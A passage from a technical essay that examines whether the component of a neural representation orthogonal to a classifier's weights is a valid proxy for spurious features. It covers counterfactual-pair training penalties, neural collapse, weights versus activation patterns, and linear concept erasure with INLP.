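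The penalty also doesn't directly address the concern behind it, which was that the classifier might exploit differences in how the network represents correlated features. By definition, the classifier is not exploiting differences in the orthogonal component, so reducing them can only affect predictions indirectly, for example by changing the layers that produce h or by removing something the classifier might have started to use later in training. The penalty can also fall because d gets shorter, with no change in its direction.

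### Gradient supervision

Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, had already trained models on edited pairs with a similar aim. They used the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the output fastest. For a pair with inputs x and x*, the edit shows which direction ought to change the label, namely x* − x. Their loss is

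1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the gradient and that difference. It is zero when they point the same way.

For a linear classifier with two labels, the gradient of the gap between the logits is w₁ − w₂ at every point. Gradient supervision applied to h would therefore require the difference between the pair's representations to lie along w₁ − w₂, as the shared-projection penalty does. Teney and colleagues did almost exactly this in their sentiment experiment. Their model averaged a text's word vectors and passed the average to a linear classifier, so the average was both the input and the hidden representation.

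Unlike the orthogonal penalty, gradient supervision depends only on the angle, so making the difference shorter does not reduce it. It also depends on the sign, whereas the orthogonal penalty is zero even if the edit moves h the wrong way, which the prediction loss must then correct. In a deep network, gradient supervision acts on the whole path from input to output and needs two extra backward passes per training step, while the orthogonal penalty needs only h and the label vectors.

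Compared with ordinary training on the same pairs, gradient supervision raised accuracy from 80.8% to 81.6% on Amazon reviews, from 63.1% to 65.4% on Twitter and from 87.4% to 88.8% on Yelp. On MultiNLI it raised accuracy from 42.4% to 46.8%, although a model trained without any edited data got 46.0%.

Teney and colleagues also replaced the true pairs with random ones as a control. In sentiment analysis, accuracy then dropped sharply, to 47.4% on Amazon reviews, so the pairing mattered. On MultiNLI, random pairs still gave 45.7%, so most of the improvement there came from something other than the information in the edits, perhaps a general regularising effect. Fan and colleagues report no such control for their penalty.

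### Results

Fan and colleagues tested their method on BERT, RoBERTa and a BiLSTM, an older network that reads a text in both directions. They trained the sentiment models on film reviews and tested them on three outside datasets: Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They trained the inference models on SNLI and tested them on the two halves of MultiNLI. The average accuracies on outside data with the human-written pairs were as follows.

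| Task | Model | Originals only | Originals and edits | With both added terms |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment | BiLSTM | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.3% |
| Sentiment | BERT | 85.4% | 88.4% | 90.1% |
| Sentiment | RoBERTa | 90.3% | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| Inference | BiLSTM | 35.5% | 34.7% | 36.2% |
| Inference | BERT | 54.3% | 63.5% | 64.7% |
| Inference | RoBERTa | 67.9% | 71.0% | 72.7% |

The average improved in every row. The BiLSTM's inference scores are not very informative, since guessing among three labels would give about 33%. The other gains over plain training on pairs are between 1.2 and 3.7 percentage points.

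The paper's largest gains, 5.9 and 5.0 points, are for RoBERTa on two sets of automatically edited reviews, one of which uses Wang and Culotta's method. RoBERTa averaged 90.3% with the original reviews alone, but only 81.6% and 83.8% with the edits. The added terms raised these averages to 87.5% and 88.8%, so RoBERTa would still have done better without the automatic edits.

Accuracy on edited test reviews sometimes fell even as accuracy on outside data rose. With the two automatic sets, BERT's accuracy on edited reviews dropped from 88.0% to 77.8% and from 72.1% to 63.8%. RoBERTa's dropped from 82.8% to 78.7% with one set and by a point with the other. The models may have come to rely less on the edited words and more on their context, which was the method's aim, or they may have become worse at using a causal feature. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

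The size of the gain for BERT is also uncertain. Without the added terms, the BERT model trained on human-written sentiment pairs averaged 89.0% on outside data in the conference version and 88.4% in the longer paper. With them, it averaged 90.1% in both, so the gain is 1.1 points in one paper and 1.7 in the other. The baselines differ more on SST-2 and the original film reviews. In the conference version, the added terms lowered BERT's accuracy from 86.9% to 84.9% on SST-2 and from 88.9% to 84.7% on the original reviews. In the longer paper, the baseline for both test sets was 84.7%, and neither loss appears. Neither paper explains the change, and their tables give one accuracy per model, with no spread across training runs.

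Fan and colleagues removed each term in turn from the sentiment models trained on human-written pairs to separate the terms' effects. They report that accuracy on outside data decreased significantly "in most cases", but they show the results only as a bar chart. This is some evidence that the orthogonal penalty contributes to the gain in sentiment analysis. They report no such test for inference, where the formula least matches the claim behind it.

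Fan and colleagues acknowledge only other limitations. They say that their assumptions about features and edits are too idealistic, that they treated causal features as independent of one another, and that complex tasks lack good edited pairs.

None of the experiments examined the orthogonal component itself. Fan and colleagues did not train a probe on it, swap directors' names to see whether it changed, or report how the angle between pair differences and the classifier's direction changed during training. Higher accuracy on outside data would be expected if the component held the correlated features, but it could also come from the IRM term, general regularisation, or the way training groups the texts.

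### A repeat by another group

Keeping each original text and its edits in the same batch, the small group of examples that the model processes at each training step, can by itself affect results. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared this arrangement with shuffling all the texts, using the ordinary prediction loss in both cases. For RoBERTa on inference, keeping the pairs together raised the average on outside tests from 63.8% to 66.0%. For most other models and tasks the change was below one point, and for T5, another language model, the inference average fell by about a point. Fan and colleagues' method needs both texts of a pair in the same batch, but they do not say whether they also kept pairs together when training their baseline models.

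Qiu and colleagues also reran the full method, with both added terms, on four language models, averaging ten training runs for sentiment and seven for inference. The method had a higher average on outside data than plain training on shuffled pairs in five of the eight combinations of model and task. In the worst case, inference with a small sentence-embedding model, its average was four points lower.

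The two papers share several test sets, so we can compare the gains directly. Averaging over SST-2, Amazon and Yelp for sentiment and over the two halves of MultiNLI for inference gives these changes, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Fan and colleagues | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| BERT, sentiment | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa, sentiment | +1.4 | +1.0 |
| BERT, inference | +1.2 | +0.4 |
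| RoBERTa, inference | +1.7 | +0.3 |

Qiu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned this one as carefully as its inventors did. Still, their averages over several runs are the better guide to its typical effect, which looks small. In its favour, sentiment accuracy varied less between runs. On Twitter posts, for instance, BERT's standard deviation was 0.7 points with the method and 2.7 without it.

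### Later methods for paired data

The rival method, PairCFR, uses contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of texts with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. An original and its edited copy have different labels, so PairCFR pushes their whole representations apart, while the orthogonal penalty pulls part of them together. Qiu and colleagues argue that comparing a text with many others, not just its edited copy, makes a model use features that the editors did not change. PairCFR had a higher average on outside data than Fan and colleagues' method in all eight combinations, so a model can evidently benefit more from edited pairs without a proxy for correlated features.

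*SALAD* (2025) also uses contrastive learning, with a language model writing the edited texts that serve as contrasting examples. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) instead uses pairs that share a label but differ in a spurious feature. Training penalises differences within each pair in how the features in h contribute to the classification through the final layer's weights. This penalty targets the spurious feature's influence on the classifier, which the orthogonal component by definition leaves out. The method requires knowing the spurious feature and producing examples in which only that feature changes.

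In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) consider a classifier that should judge how helpful a product review is, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. To train it to ignore the reviewer's opinion, an editor rewrites reviews to express the opposite opinion. An editor who reads a cheerful review will probably assume that the reviewer liked the product, and write a negative version. If the reviewer was being sarcastic, the opposite version would look quite different. They proved that a model trained only on edits based on the most likely reading can remain sensitive to the feature it was supposed to ignore.

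Researchers still train current language models on edited examples, but they usually just add these examples to the training data. *Macro* (2026) and *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) both did this, without an orthogonal penalty. *Macro* trained Gemma3-12B and kept only the generated edits that produced the intended label. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* used model-written edits in several languages and tested the resulting classifiers on human-written edits, and robustness generally improved on a topic-classification dataset.

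No published study appears to have tested the proxy on a current language model. Qiu and colleagues describe the models they tested, which include BERT and RoBERTa, as relatively old and moderately sized. For a model that answers by generating the word "positive" or "negative", one would also have to decide how to define the orthogonal component, because the final layer has a label vector for every token in the vocabulary. One could use the part of h orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for those two words, but that part would still affect the probabilities of all the other tokens.

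## What happens to the orthogonal component during training?

The classification loss has zero gradient with respect to the orthogonal component, because moving h in those directions leaves the prediction unchanged. The component still changes during training because the layers that compute it also compute the part of h that the classifier uses, and because updates to the classifier's weights change which directions are orthogonal to them.

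### The gradient with respect to h

The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, −log p(t), where p(t) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label t. Its gradient with respect to the logits is p − y. Here p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 in the position of the correct label and zeros elsewhere. The logits are Wh, so the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to h:

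g = Wᵀ(p − y) = Σₖ (p(k) − yₖ) wₖ.

The entries of p and of y both add up to 1, so those of p − y add up to 0. Subtracting the correct label's vector wₜ from every wₖ therefore leaves the sum unchanged, and it simplifies to

g = Σₖ p(k) (wₖ − wₜ).

The gradient g is a weighted sum of differences between label vectors, so it lies in the decision subspace. With w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and h = (2, 1), the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. If label 1 is correct, g = 0.27 × (−1, 1). Gradient descent then pushes h along (1, −1) and not along the ignored direction (1, 1).

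The derivation applies to h after any normalisation. Before normalisation, the loss also pushes on the part of the vector outside the decision subspace, because that part affects how much the vector is rescaled. With two labels and no bias terms, gradient descent pushes that part to shrink when the prediction is correct and to grow when it is wrong.

### Why the component changes anyway

Training changes h only indirectly, by adjusting the network's parameters. Suppose one parameter u determines both entries of h = (u, 2u), and the head uses only the first. A step that raises u by 1 to improve the score also raises the unused second entry by 2. Real networks share millions of parameters across directions of h and across inputs, so a step that corrects one review's score can move another review's orthogonal component.

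Chandrasekhar and Melnyk give an exact case in which a network predicts a point on a sphere through four numbers, and one combination of those numbers has no effect on the point. The gradient along that combination is zero, but the combination's value can still drift as the shared layers change.

Training also changes which part of h the head uses. The gradient with respect to W is (p − y)hᵀ, so each label vector moves by a multiple of all of h, including the orthogonal component. With two labels, if label 1 is correct, a step of size η changes w₁ − w₂ by 2η p(2) h. If w₁ − w₂ is (1, 0), h is (3, 4) and 2η p(2) is 0.01, the difference becomes (1.03, 0.04), and the head has started to use the second entry. Over many examples, these contributions cancel unless the entry is correlated with the model's remaining errors. The head therefore tends to start using an ignored feature if that feature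 would help predict the training labels.

The movement of W matters in language models. They have far more labels than dimensions, so most of p − y is lost when Wᵀ maps it back to h. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that 95 to 99% of the length of p − y is lost in models from five families, and argued that this slows training. But Murugan (2026) pointed out in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* that the part that never reaches h still updates W. When Murugan removed that part from W's updates in a small model, the loss on held-out text rose from 2.26 to 2.89.

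Weight decay, which is routinely used to shrink a network's weights during training, tends to shrink h as well. If we treat h as a free variable and add a penalty (λ/2)‖h‖² to the loss, the gradient with respect to the orthogonal component r is λr, because the prediction loss doesn't depend on r. With W fixed, r would therefore decay towards zero.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers across three types of network and seven datasets, and continued well after the training error was almost zero. The representations of training images with the same label moved closer to their class mean. The class means, measured from the average of all the images, approached equal lengths and the widest possible equal angles between them, which for three labels is 120 degrees.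 The label vectors lined up with these centred means. The researchers named this pattern neural collapse.

If the collapse were complete, the representation of every training example with label k would be

h = m + a wₖ,

where m is the overall mean and a is the same number for all labels. The label vectors would sum to zero and so lie in the decision subspace. The orthogonal component would then be the part of m outside that subspace, identical for every training example. Whatever its length, it could contain no information about a review's director, style or sentiment. The distance that Fan and colleagues penalise would also be zero for every training pair, even without the penalty, if both texts shared one projection.

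*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) proves that weight decay leads to this pattern in a simplified model that treats every h as a free variable and ignores how a network would compute it. If the labels are equally common and h has at least as many dimensions as there are labels, every solution with the lowest possible loss makes h a multiple of its own label vector. The mean m and the orthogonal component are then both zero. Many networks end with a step that allows no negative entries in h, and in those a shared nonzero mean remains.

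The proof also shows how the ignored directions can matter in training. When the simplified model reaches a flat point that is not optimal, Zhu and colleagues found a way to lower the loss using directions in the null space of W. At such a point h has no component in the null space, so moving only h or only W along these directions leaves the logits unchanged. Moving both by a small amount ε changes the logits by about ε², which can be enough to escape the flat point.

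### How far real networks collapse

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes collapse as gradual, beginning before the training error reaches zero. Complete collapse takes prolonged training after that point, according to *MahaVar* (2026). Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 to 350 passes through their data, whereas Fan and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa for 10. There is therefore little reason to assume that Fan and colleagues' models had collapsed.

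The standard measure of collapse can't settle the matter, because it leaves out the orthogonal component. It is

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) / K,

where Σ_W describes the variation of h within classes, Σ_B describes the variation between class means, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The measure compares the two kinds of variation direction by direction, but the pseudoinverse drops every direction in which the class means do not differ. Once the class means have lined up with the label vectors, the dropped directions are exactly those that the classifier ignores. A value near zero is therefore compatible with plenty of variation in the orthogonal component. *CÆNL* (2026) cautions more generally that one such ratio cannot verify the whole pattern.

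In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024), Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues measured the ignored part directly in regression networks, which predict numbers instead of labels. They rescaled each h to length 1 and computed the squared length of the part outside the row space of W, the relevant subspace when there is no softmax. Across six datasets, for tasks including robot control, driving and estimating age from faces, this quantity fell towards zero during training. This required weight decay, but a small amount was enough. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) explains the effect with the same free-variable model that Zhu and colleagues used.

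Classification may not need weight decay for a similar result. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) proves that, for small networks and easily separated data, the weights grow without limit and the representations of each class collapse to a single direction. A likely reason for the difference is that squared error has no gradient once the predictions match the targets, while cross-entropy can always fall further if the logit gaps widen, so the part of h that the classifier uses can keep growing until it is much larger than the rest.

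Even a small remainder can be informative. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of the image dataset CIFAR-10 into five, pairing airplanes with dogs, for example. They trained a network on the five labels until it showed the usual signs of collapse. They then split each merged class into two clusters without using the original labels, and trained a linear probe to predict the clusters. The probe recovered the original ten classes with 93% accuracy on test images, about the same accuracy as the network reaches when trained on all ten labels. The clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

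Distinguishing airplanes from dogs does not help a five-label classifier that gives them the same label, and its decision subspace has at most four dimensions. The orthogonal component may plausibly encode the difference, but Yang and colleagues did not separate that component from the rest of h.

Collapse on the training set also does not necessarily extend to new inputs. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that collapse did not hold on CIFAR-10's test images, and that in several settings more collapse in training was associated with worse test performance. Yang and colleagues cite another study that did find collapse on test data. In *NECO* (2023), Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues found that the average representation of images from other datasets became closer to orthogonal to the class means as training went on.

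### Following fixed directions through training

Chandrasekhar and Melnyk tracked the ignored part of h during training. They drew 256 random directions, removed the part of each that lay in the row space of W, and kept the directions fixed. At each checkpoint, they rescaled the ignored part of h to length 1 and projected it onto every direction. They tested how well each projection predicted the fully trained model's error on the same example.

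They trained five models from different random seeds on each of three tasks: estimating which way surfaces face in photographs of rooms, filling in the masked centre of a small image, and classifying images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels. The table gives R² on held-out data, averaged over directions and models. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than guessing the average.

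| Task | Entries in h | Ignored dimensions, at least | R² before training | R² after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Surface orientation | 128 | 125 | 0.017 | 0.052 |
| Filling in images | 192 | 144 | 0.0008 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-100 classification | 192 | 92 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

In the first two tasks, the ignored part came to contain more information about difficulty, although the loss gave it no direct gradient. Because of the rescaling, a simple change in its length cannot explain this. Nothing similar happened in classification, even though accuracy rose from 1% to 71%. Image filling and classification used the same images and nearly the same network, so the difference probably comes from the task or the loss, but three tasks are too few to tell which.

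Chandrasekhar and Melnyk defined the ignored subspace by the final W and used it at every checkpoint. W was different early in training, so the "before" values may partly reflect directions the head was using at the time.

The low values for single directions don't show that the ignored part lacks information about difficulty. Suppose it has 92 uncorrelated entries with equal variance, and one of them equals the difficulty. A probe fitted to all 92 would reach an R² of 1. A random direction would usually put little weight on that entry, so its squared correlation with difficulty would average 1/92, or about 0.011. If the informative entry varied less than the others, the average would be lower.

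The classification results are consistent with such hidden information. After training, the average squared correlation between a single direction and difficulty was 0.0021, barely above its starting value but about twenty times what chance would give with 10,000 test images. Under the equal-variance assumption, 92 perpendicular directions would together explain about a fifth of the variation in difficulty. That estimate is probably too high, because the same calculation for the whole of h gives 0.44, while a linear probe that Chandrasekhar and Melnyk fitted to it reached 0.19.

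During training, that probe's R² rose from 0.005 to 0.19, while the R² for single random directions stayed near zero. But the probe also had access to the part of h that the classifier uses, so its R² doesn't show how much information the ignored part contained. A probe fitted to the ignored part alone would show this, but the paper doesn't report one.

### Three ways to lower the orthogonal penalty

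Fan and colleagues' penalty acts directly on the orthogonal component, which cross-entropy does not. The rest of this paragraph is a deduction from the formula, not a reported result, and it assumes one projection P for both texts. The penalty is then ‖d − Pd‖², with d = h − h* as before, and its gradient with respect to h is 2(d − Pd). This gradient is orthogonal to the decision subspace, so the penalty and the prediction loss push h in perpendicular directions.

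The penalty falls as intended if the network learns to represent a pair's correlated features, such as the name "Nolan", in the same way.

The penalty also falls if the whole orthogonal component shrinks. Halving every orthogonal component cuts the penalty to a quarter and leaves every prediction unchanged, but it doesn't align the two texts any better, since they still differ by the same fraction of the component's length. Weight decay encourages this shrinkage anyway. A falling penalty is therefore weak evidence of alignment unless one divides the distance by the length of the components.

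Finally, the penalty falls if a difference between the two texts moves into the decision subspace, where it no longer counts. The network can move the difference, or W can turn towards it. With two labels and v = w₁ − w₂, the penalty for one pair is

‖d‖² − (v · d)² / ‖v‖².

If the representations are held fixed, the sum of this quantity over all pairs is smallest when v points along the direction in which the paired texts differ most. The formula does not depend on why they differ in that direction.

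Suppose editors often make a review negative by putting quotation marks around words of praise, as one of Kaushik and colleagues' workers did. Let the first entry of h measure the sentiment of the words and the second the use of quotation marks, compared with the average. A favourable text has h = (1, −1), its unfavourable partner has h* = (−1, 1), and d = (2, −2). If v = (1, 0), the classifier uses only the words, the penalty is 4 and the gap between the two scores is 2. If v rotates to (0.71, −0.71) without changing length, the penalty drops to 0 and the gap widens to 2.83, so the prediction loss falls too.

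For a new favourable review with many quotation marks, h = (1, 1), the first classifier gives a score of 1 and the second gives 0, which favours neither class. Both losses improved on the training pairs, but the classifier learned to rely on an editing habit.

This can happen because the two texts of a pair have opposite labels, so any difference that consistently follows the direction of the edit predicts the label. For example, Joshi and He confirmed that contradictory hypotheses in the inference data contain extra negations. A trace that editing leaves on every edited text is less dangerous when the edited texts are balanced between labels, since using it would lower the penalty but worsen the predictions.

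The positive feedback that Fan and colleagues expected can therefore reinforce a classifier's mistakes as well as correct them. Once the classifier uses quotation marks, the penalty no longer discourages the network from representing them differently in the two texts. If an edit changes a causal feature that the classifier has not yet learned to use, that change counts as misalignment, and the penalty pushes the network to erase it.

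The problem is greatest at the start of training. A new two-label head on BERT has random weights, and a random direction in 768 dimensions captures on average 1/768 of the squared length of d. About 99.9% of the difference between "dull" and "gripping" therefore counts towards the penalty, along with everything else that the edit changed. The causal signal probably survives in most cases, because Fan and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of only 0.1 and the prediction loss soon turns the head's weights towards useful directions.

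But the prediction loss favours any difference that predicts the training labels, whether causal or an artefact. If all such differences within the pairs were causal, moving them into the decision subspace would be an improvement, and the feedback would lead to the right classifier. Whether they are all causal depends on how the editors worked, and the penalty can't establish that.

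## Does "orthogonal to the weights" mean "unrelated to the label"?

The component orthogonal to the weights never affects the score, but it can still predict the label. Orthogonality describes only the angle between a direction and the weights. A direction is unrelated to the label if knowing the value along it doesn't help in guessing the label, and that depends on the data.

### Two classes with unequal noise

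Suppose h has two entries, and favourable and unfavourable reviews are equally common. The average h is (1, 1) for favourable reviews and (−1, −1) for unfavourable ones. Within each class, the entries are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for the first entry and 4 for the second.

The averages of both entries differ between the classes by the same amount, but the second entry is noisier, so the best linear classifier gives it less weight. With independent entries, each weight is the entry's average divided by its variance, which gives w = (1, 0.25). The score s = h₁ + 0.25h₂ averages 1.25 for favourable reviews and −1.25 for unfavourable ones, with a standard deviation of 1.12. Its sign matches the label about 87% of the time.

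The direction (−0.25, 1) is orthogonal to w. The value of h along it, t = h₂ − 0.25h₁, averages 0.75 for favourable reviews and −0.75 for unfavourable ones, with a standard deviation of 2.02. Someone who saw only t could guess the label correctly 64.5% of the time.

But t is no help to someone who already knows s. The two values vary together within each class, since both depend on h₁ and h₂. If y is +1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, the average of t at a given score is

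0.75y + 0.6(s − 1.25y) = 0.6s,

and y cancels out. Among reviews with a score of 1, favourable and unfavourable ones have the same distribution of t. Everything that t reveals about the label is already in s.

This redundancy depends on the classifier being the best one for the data. If the head used only the first entry, its weights would be (1, 0) and its accuracy would be 84%. The orthogonal component would then be the second entry, which predicts the label correctly 69% of the time on its own. Using both entries would raise the accuracy to 87%. A causal feature that the head has not learned to use would likewise be in the orthogonal component and help predict the label.

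A value can also be unrelated to the label and still improve predictions. The difference h₁ − h₂ averages zero in both classes, so it is useless alone. Predictions from the sum h₁ + h₂ alone are right 81% of the time. Adding the difference can raise accuracy to 87%, because it helps correct for noise in the sum.

### When the class averages agree

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average representations of the two classes, and let P be the projection onto the decision subspace. The class averages of the orthogonal component differ by

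(μ₊ − μ₋) − P(μ₊ − μ₋).

This is zero only if μ₊ − μ₋ lies in the decision subspace. With two labels, the difference between the class means must be parallel to the weights, which here are the difference between the label vectors. In the example, the means differ by (2, 2), which is not parallel to the weights (1, 0.25). If both variances were 1, the best weights would be (1, 1), which is parallel to (2, 2), and the condition would hold.

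Complete neural collapse also satisfies the condition, but a network that stops training earlier need not.

Equal averages guarantee only that a linear classifier cannot use the component. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) stresses that nonlinear predictors may still recover the label. For example, suppose the orthogonal component is always 3 or −3 for favourable reviews, equally often, and 0 for unfavourable ones. Its average is zero in both classes, but its size determines the label.

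### Why good weights do not point along the class means

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained why a sensor's weight can differ from its relation to the label in brain recordings. Researchers train linear classifiers to distinguish mental states using data from many sensors, and often take a large weight as a sign that a sensor picks up the relevant activity. Haufe and colleagues warned that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut the wrong tissue.

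In the simplest case, one sensor records s + d, a signal of interest plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, and another sensor records only d. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers s exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the first's, although the second sensor records none of s.

The distractor moves both readings equally, along (1, 1), which is orthogonal to the weights. The orthogonal component therefore contains all of the distractor, which is consistent with the proxy argument. But the component is proportional to the sum of the readings, s + 2d, so it also contains some of the signal. If an edit changes s by 2 and leaves d alone, the representation moves by (2, 0), and half of the squared length of that change lies in the orthogonal direction. Fan and colleagues' penalty, computed with one shared projection,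 would count that half as misaligned correlated features, although the edit changed only the signal.

In Haufe and colleagues' next case, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise in the two sensors is negatively correlated. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the sensor with no class difference gets twice the weight of the informative one. With the variances they chose, this classifier is right about 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the direction orthogonal to those weights, (2, −1), is right about 90% of the time.

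They call the weights a filter, because the weights extract the signal, and contrast them with an activation pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. For a single score s = w · h, the pattern is

a = Σw / Var(s),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of h over all the data, both classes together. Each entry of a is the average change in the matching entry of h when the score rises by 1. In the two-variance example, Σ has 2 and 5 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere, so a = (0.8, 0.8). The pattern is parallel to the difference of class means, even though the weights are not.

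Weights and pattern point in the same direction if the entries of h are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues note that channels in real brain recordings are rarely uncorrelated. Researchers still convert weights to patterns for this reason. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, made this conversion and found the raw weights unsuitable for direct interpretation.

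Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, carried the argument over to neural networks. Leaving out random noise, their model of the data is

h = a s + B n,

where s is the signal that determines the label, n is a list of distractors, and the columns of B are the directions in which the distractors move h. To recover s exactly, the weights must satisfy w · a = 1 and be orthogonal to every column of B. Infinitely many weight vectors satisfy w · a = 1, and the distractors narrow the choice. The signal's own direction a need not be orthogonal to the distractors, so w need not point along a.

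Subtracting the projection onto w from h leaves

B n + (a − w / ‖w‖²) s.

In this model, the orthogonal component therefore contains every distractor in full. It also contains part of the signal unless a is parallel to w, so it does not isolate the nuisances.

However, Kindermans and colleagues assume that the distractors are uncorrelated with the signal. A director's name that is correlated with praise in the training reviews violates this assumption, and a classifier can lower its loss by using the name instead of cancelling it. Edited pairs come closer to meeting the assumption because the same name appears with both labels.

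### Weights and patterns inside trained networks

The same divergence occurs in trained image classifiers. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compares two estimates of the direction that represents a concept, such as a timestamp that the researchers inserted into some photographs of skin lesions. The first is the weight vector of a linear classifier trained to detect the concept in a layer's output. The second is the difference between the average representations with and without the concept, which is the pattern for a two-valued label.

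To find the true direction, the researchers ran the same image through the network with and without the concept and recorded how its representation changed. They did this at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, for three concepts or sets of concepts in different datasets. The difference between the two groups' average representations was always closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights were, although the weights separated the two groups of images better.

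They then retrained networks with a penalty on sensitivity to the estimated timestamp direction. In the original VGG16, 62% of the relevance that an explanation method assigned to the image fell on the timestamp. Retraining reduced this share to 26% when the direction was estimated as a difference of averages, but only to between 54% and 60% when it was estimated from classifier weights. In ResNet18, another image classifier, all the estimates reduced the share from 30% to 28 or 29%.

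Using the wrong direction for a concept can also mislead us about what a network ignores. In a two-dimensional test, Pahde and colleagues gave a model weights of (1, −1) and a concept that moved the data along (1, 1), so the concept had no effect on the model's output. Using the difference of averages as the concept's direction correctly gave a sensitivity of zero, but using a concept classifier's weights gave positive or negative values depending on the angle of the unrelated noise.

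### The split depends on the units of h

The entries of h have no natural units. If a network halves the second entry of h and doubles the matching weights, every prediction stays the same. More generally, for any invertible matrix A, one can replace h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹, since

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh.

Many networks could make this kind of change during training. For example, when a final LayerNorm multiplies each entry by a learned weight, that weight can shrink while the matching column of W grows.

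In the two-variance example, halving the second entry moves the class means to ±(1, 0.5) and makes both variances 1. The weights become (1, 0.5), parallel to the difference between the class means. The orthogonal direction is now (−0.5, 1), and the value along it has the same distribution in both classes, with mean zero, so it is unrelated to the label.

Other changes of units make the orthogonal component more informative:

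| Change to h | Weights | Accuracy of classifier | Accuracy from orthogonal direction alone |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | (1, 0.25) | 87% | 64.5% |
| Halve the second entry | (1, 0.5) | 87% | 50% |
| Multiply the second entry by 10 | (1, 0.025) | 87% | 69% |
| Multiply the first entry by 10 | (0.1, 0.25) | 87% | 83% |

All four rows describe the same classifier, since each review gets the same probability in every row. How much one can learn about the label from the orthogonal component therefore depends on the choice of units.

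Halving the second entry is an example of whitening, a change of coordinates that gives the data equal variance in every direction. If the classes share a covariance matrix, whitening with it makes the best weights parallel to the difference of class means. Whitening with the covariance of the whole dataset, which requires no labels, has the same effect if W is the best linear classifier for that data. If the head has missed a useful feature, the orthogonal component still contains that feature's label information after whitening.

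Any such change of units does not change which moves the classifier ignores. Moving h by (−1, 4) in the original units leaves the score unchanged, and so does the same move after the second coordinate is halved, when it becomes (−1, 2). But the change of units does alter each input's component along the ignored directions. A review with h = (1, 1) has an orthogonal component of (−0.18, 0.71) in the original units. After halving, h is (1, 0.5), which is parallel to the weights, so its orthogonal component is zero.

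The results differ because stretching one axis does not preserve right angles. In the original units, the orthogonal component is h minus a multiple of (1, 0.25). The whitened calculation, translated back into those units, subtracts a multiple of (1, 1). Both results lie along the direction the classifier ignores, but only subtracting along (1, 1) can cancel the difference between the class means.

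Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that when a new linear classifier is fitted without regularisation to projected representations, its predictions depend on which directions the projection maps to zero, not on the subspace it projects onto. To leave no linear information about a label, the projection must map the covariance between h and the label to zero. For two classes, this means mapping the difference of class means to zero. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on concept erasure (removing a chosen property from representations), states that a perpendicular projection is generally not the least disruptive way to meet this condition.

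The choice of units also affects Fan and colleagues' penalty. For a pair of reviews whose representations are the two class means, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the penalty with a shared projection is 2.1 in the original units and 0 after halving the second entry. Training can therefore also lower the penalty by rescaling h and W together, without representing the pair's correlated features more consistently.

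### Removing a classifier's direction from real representations

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), a method for removing protected attributes, such as gender, from representations. INLP trains a linear classifier with the attribute as its label, then projects the representations onto the null space of the classifier's weights, which keeps only the part orthogonal to them. It then trains a new classifier on that part to test whether it still reveals the label, and repeats the process.

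"Null It Out" applies iterative nullspace projection to GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. Each round trains a linear classifier and projects the vectors onto the space orthogonal to its weights. Before the first round, a linear classifier could tell words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 54.4% after 10 rounds and 49.3% after 35. A small nonlinear network trained on the vectors after round 35 still reached 85.0%.

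For short biographies, the researchers used 100 classifiers on word counts, 150 on sums of word vectors and 300 on BERT's 768-dimensional representations. They trained each classifier on people from a single profession so that gender would not remain readable within professions. They chose the number of classifiers in advance rather than finding the minimum needed. Still, the early results suggested to them that dozens to hundreds of directions encode gender.

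Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) revised that view in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. Their newer method, R-LACE, trains a classifier and a projection against each other, the classifier to predict gender and the projection to prevent that prediction. The results below are for BERT representations of biographies, reduced to 300 dimensions, without fine-tuning BERT.

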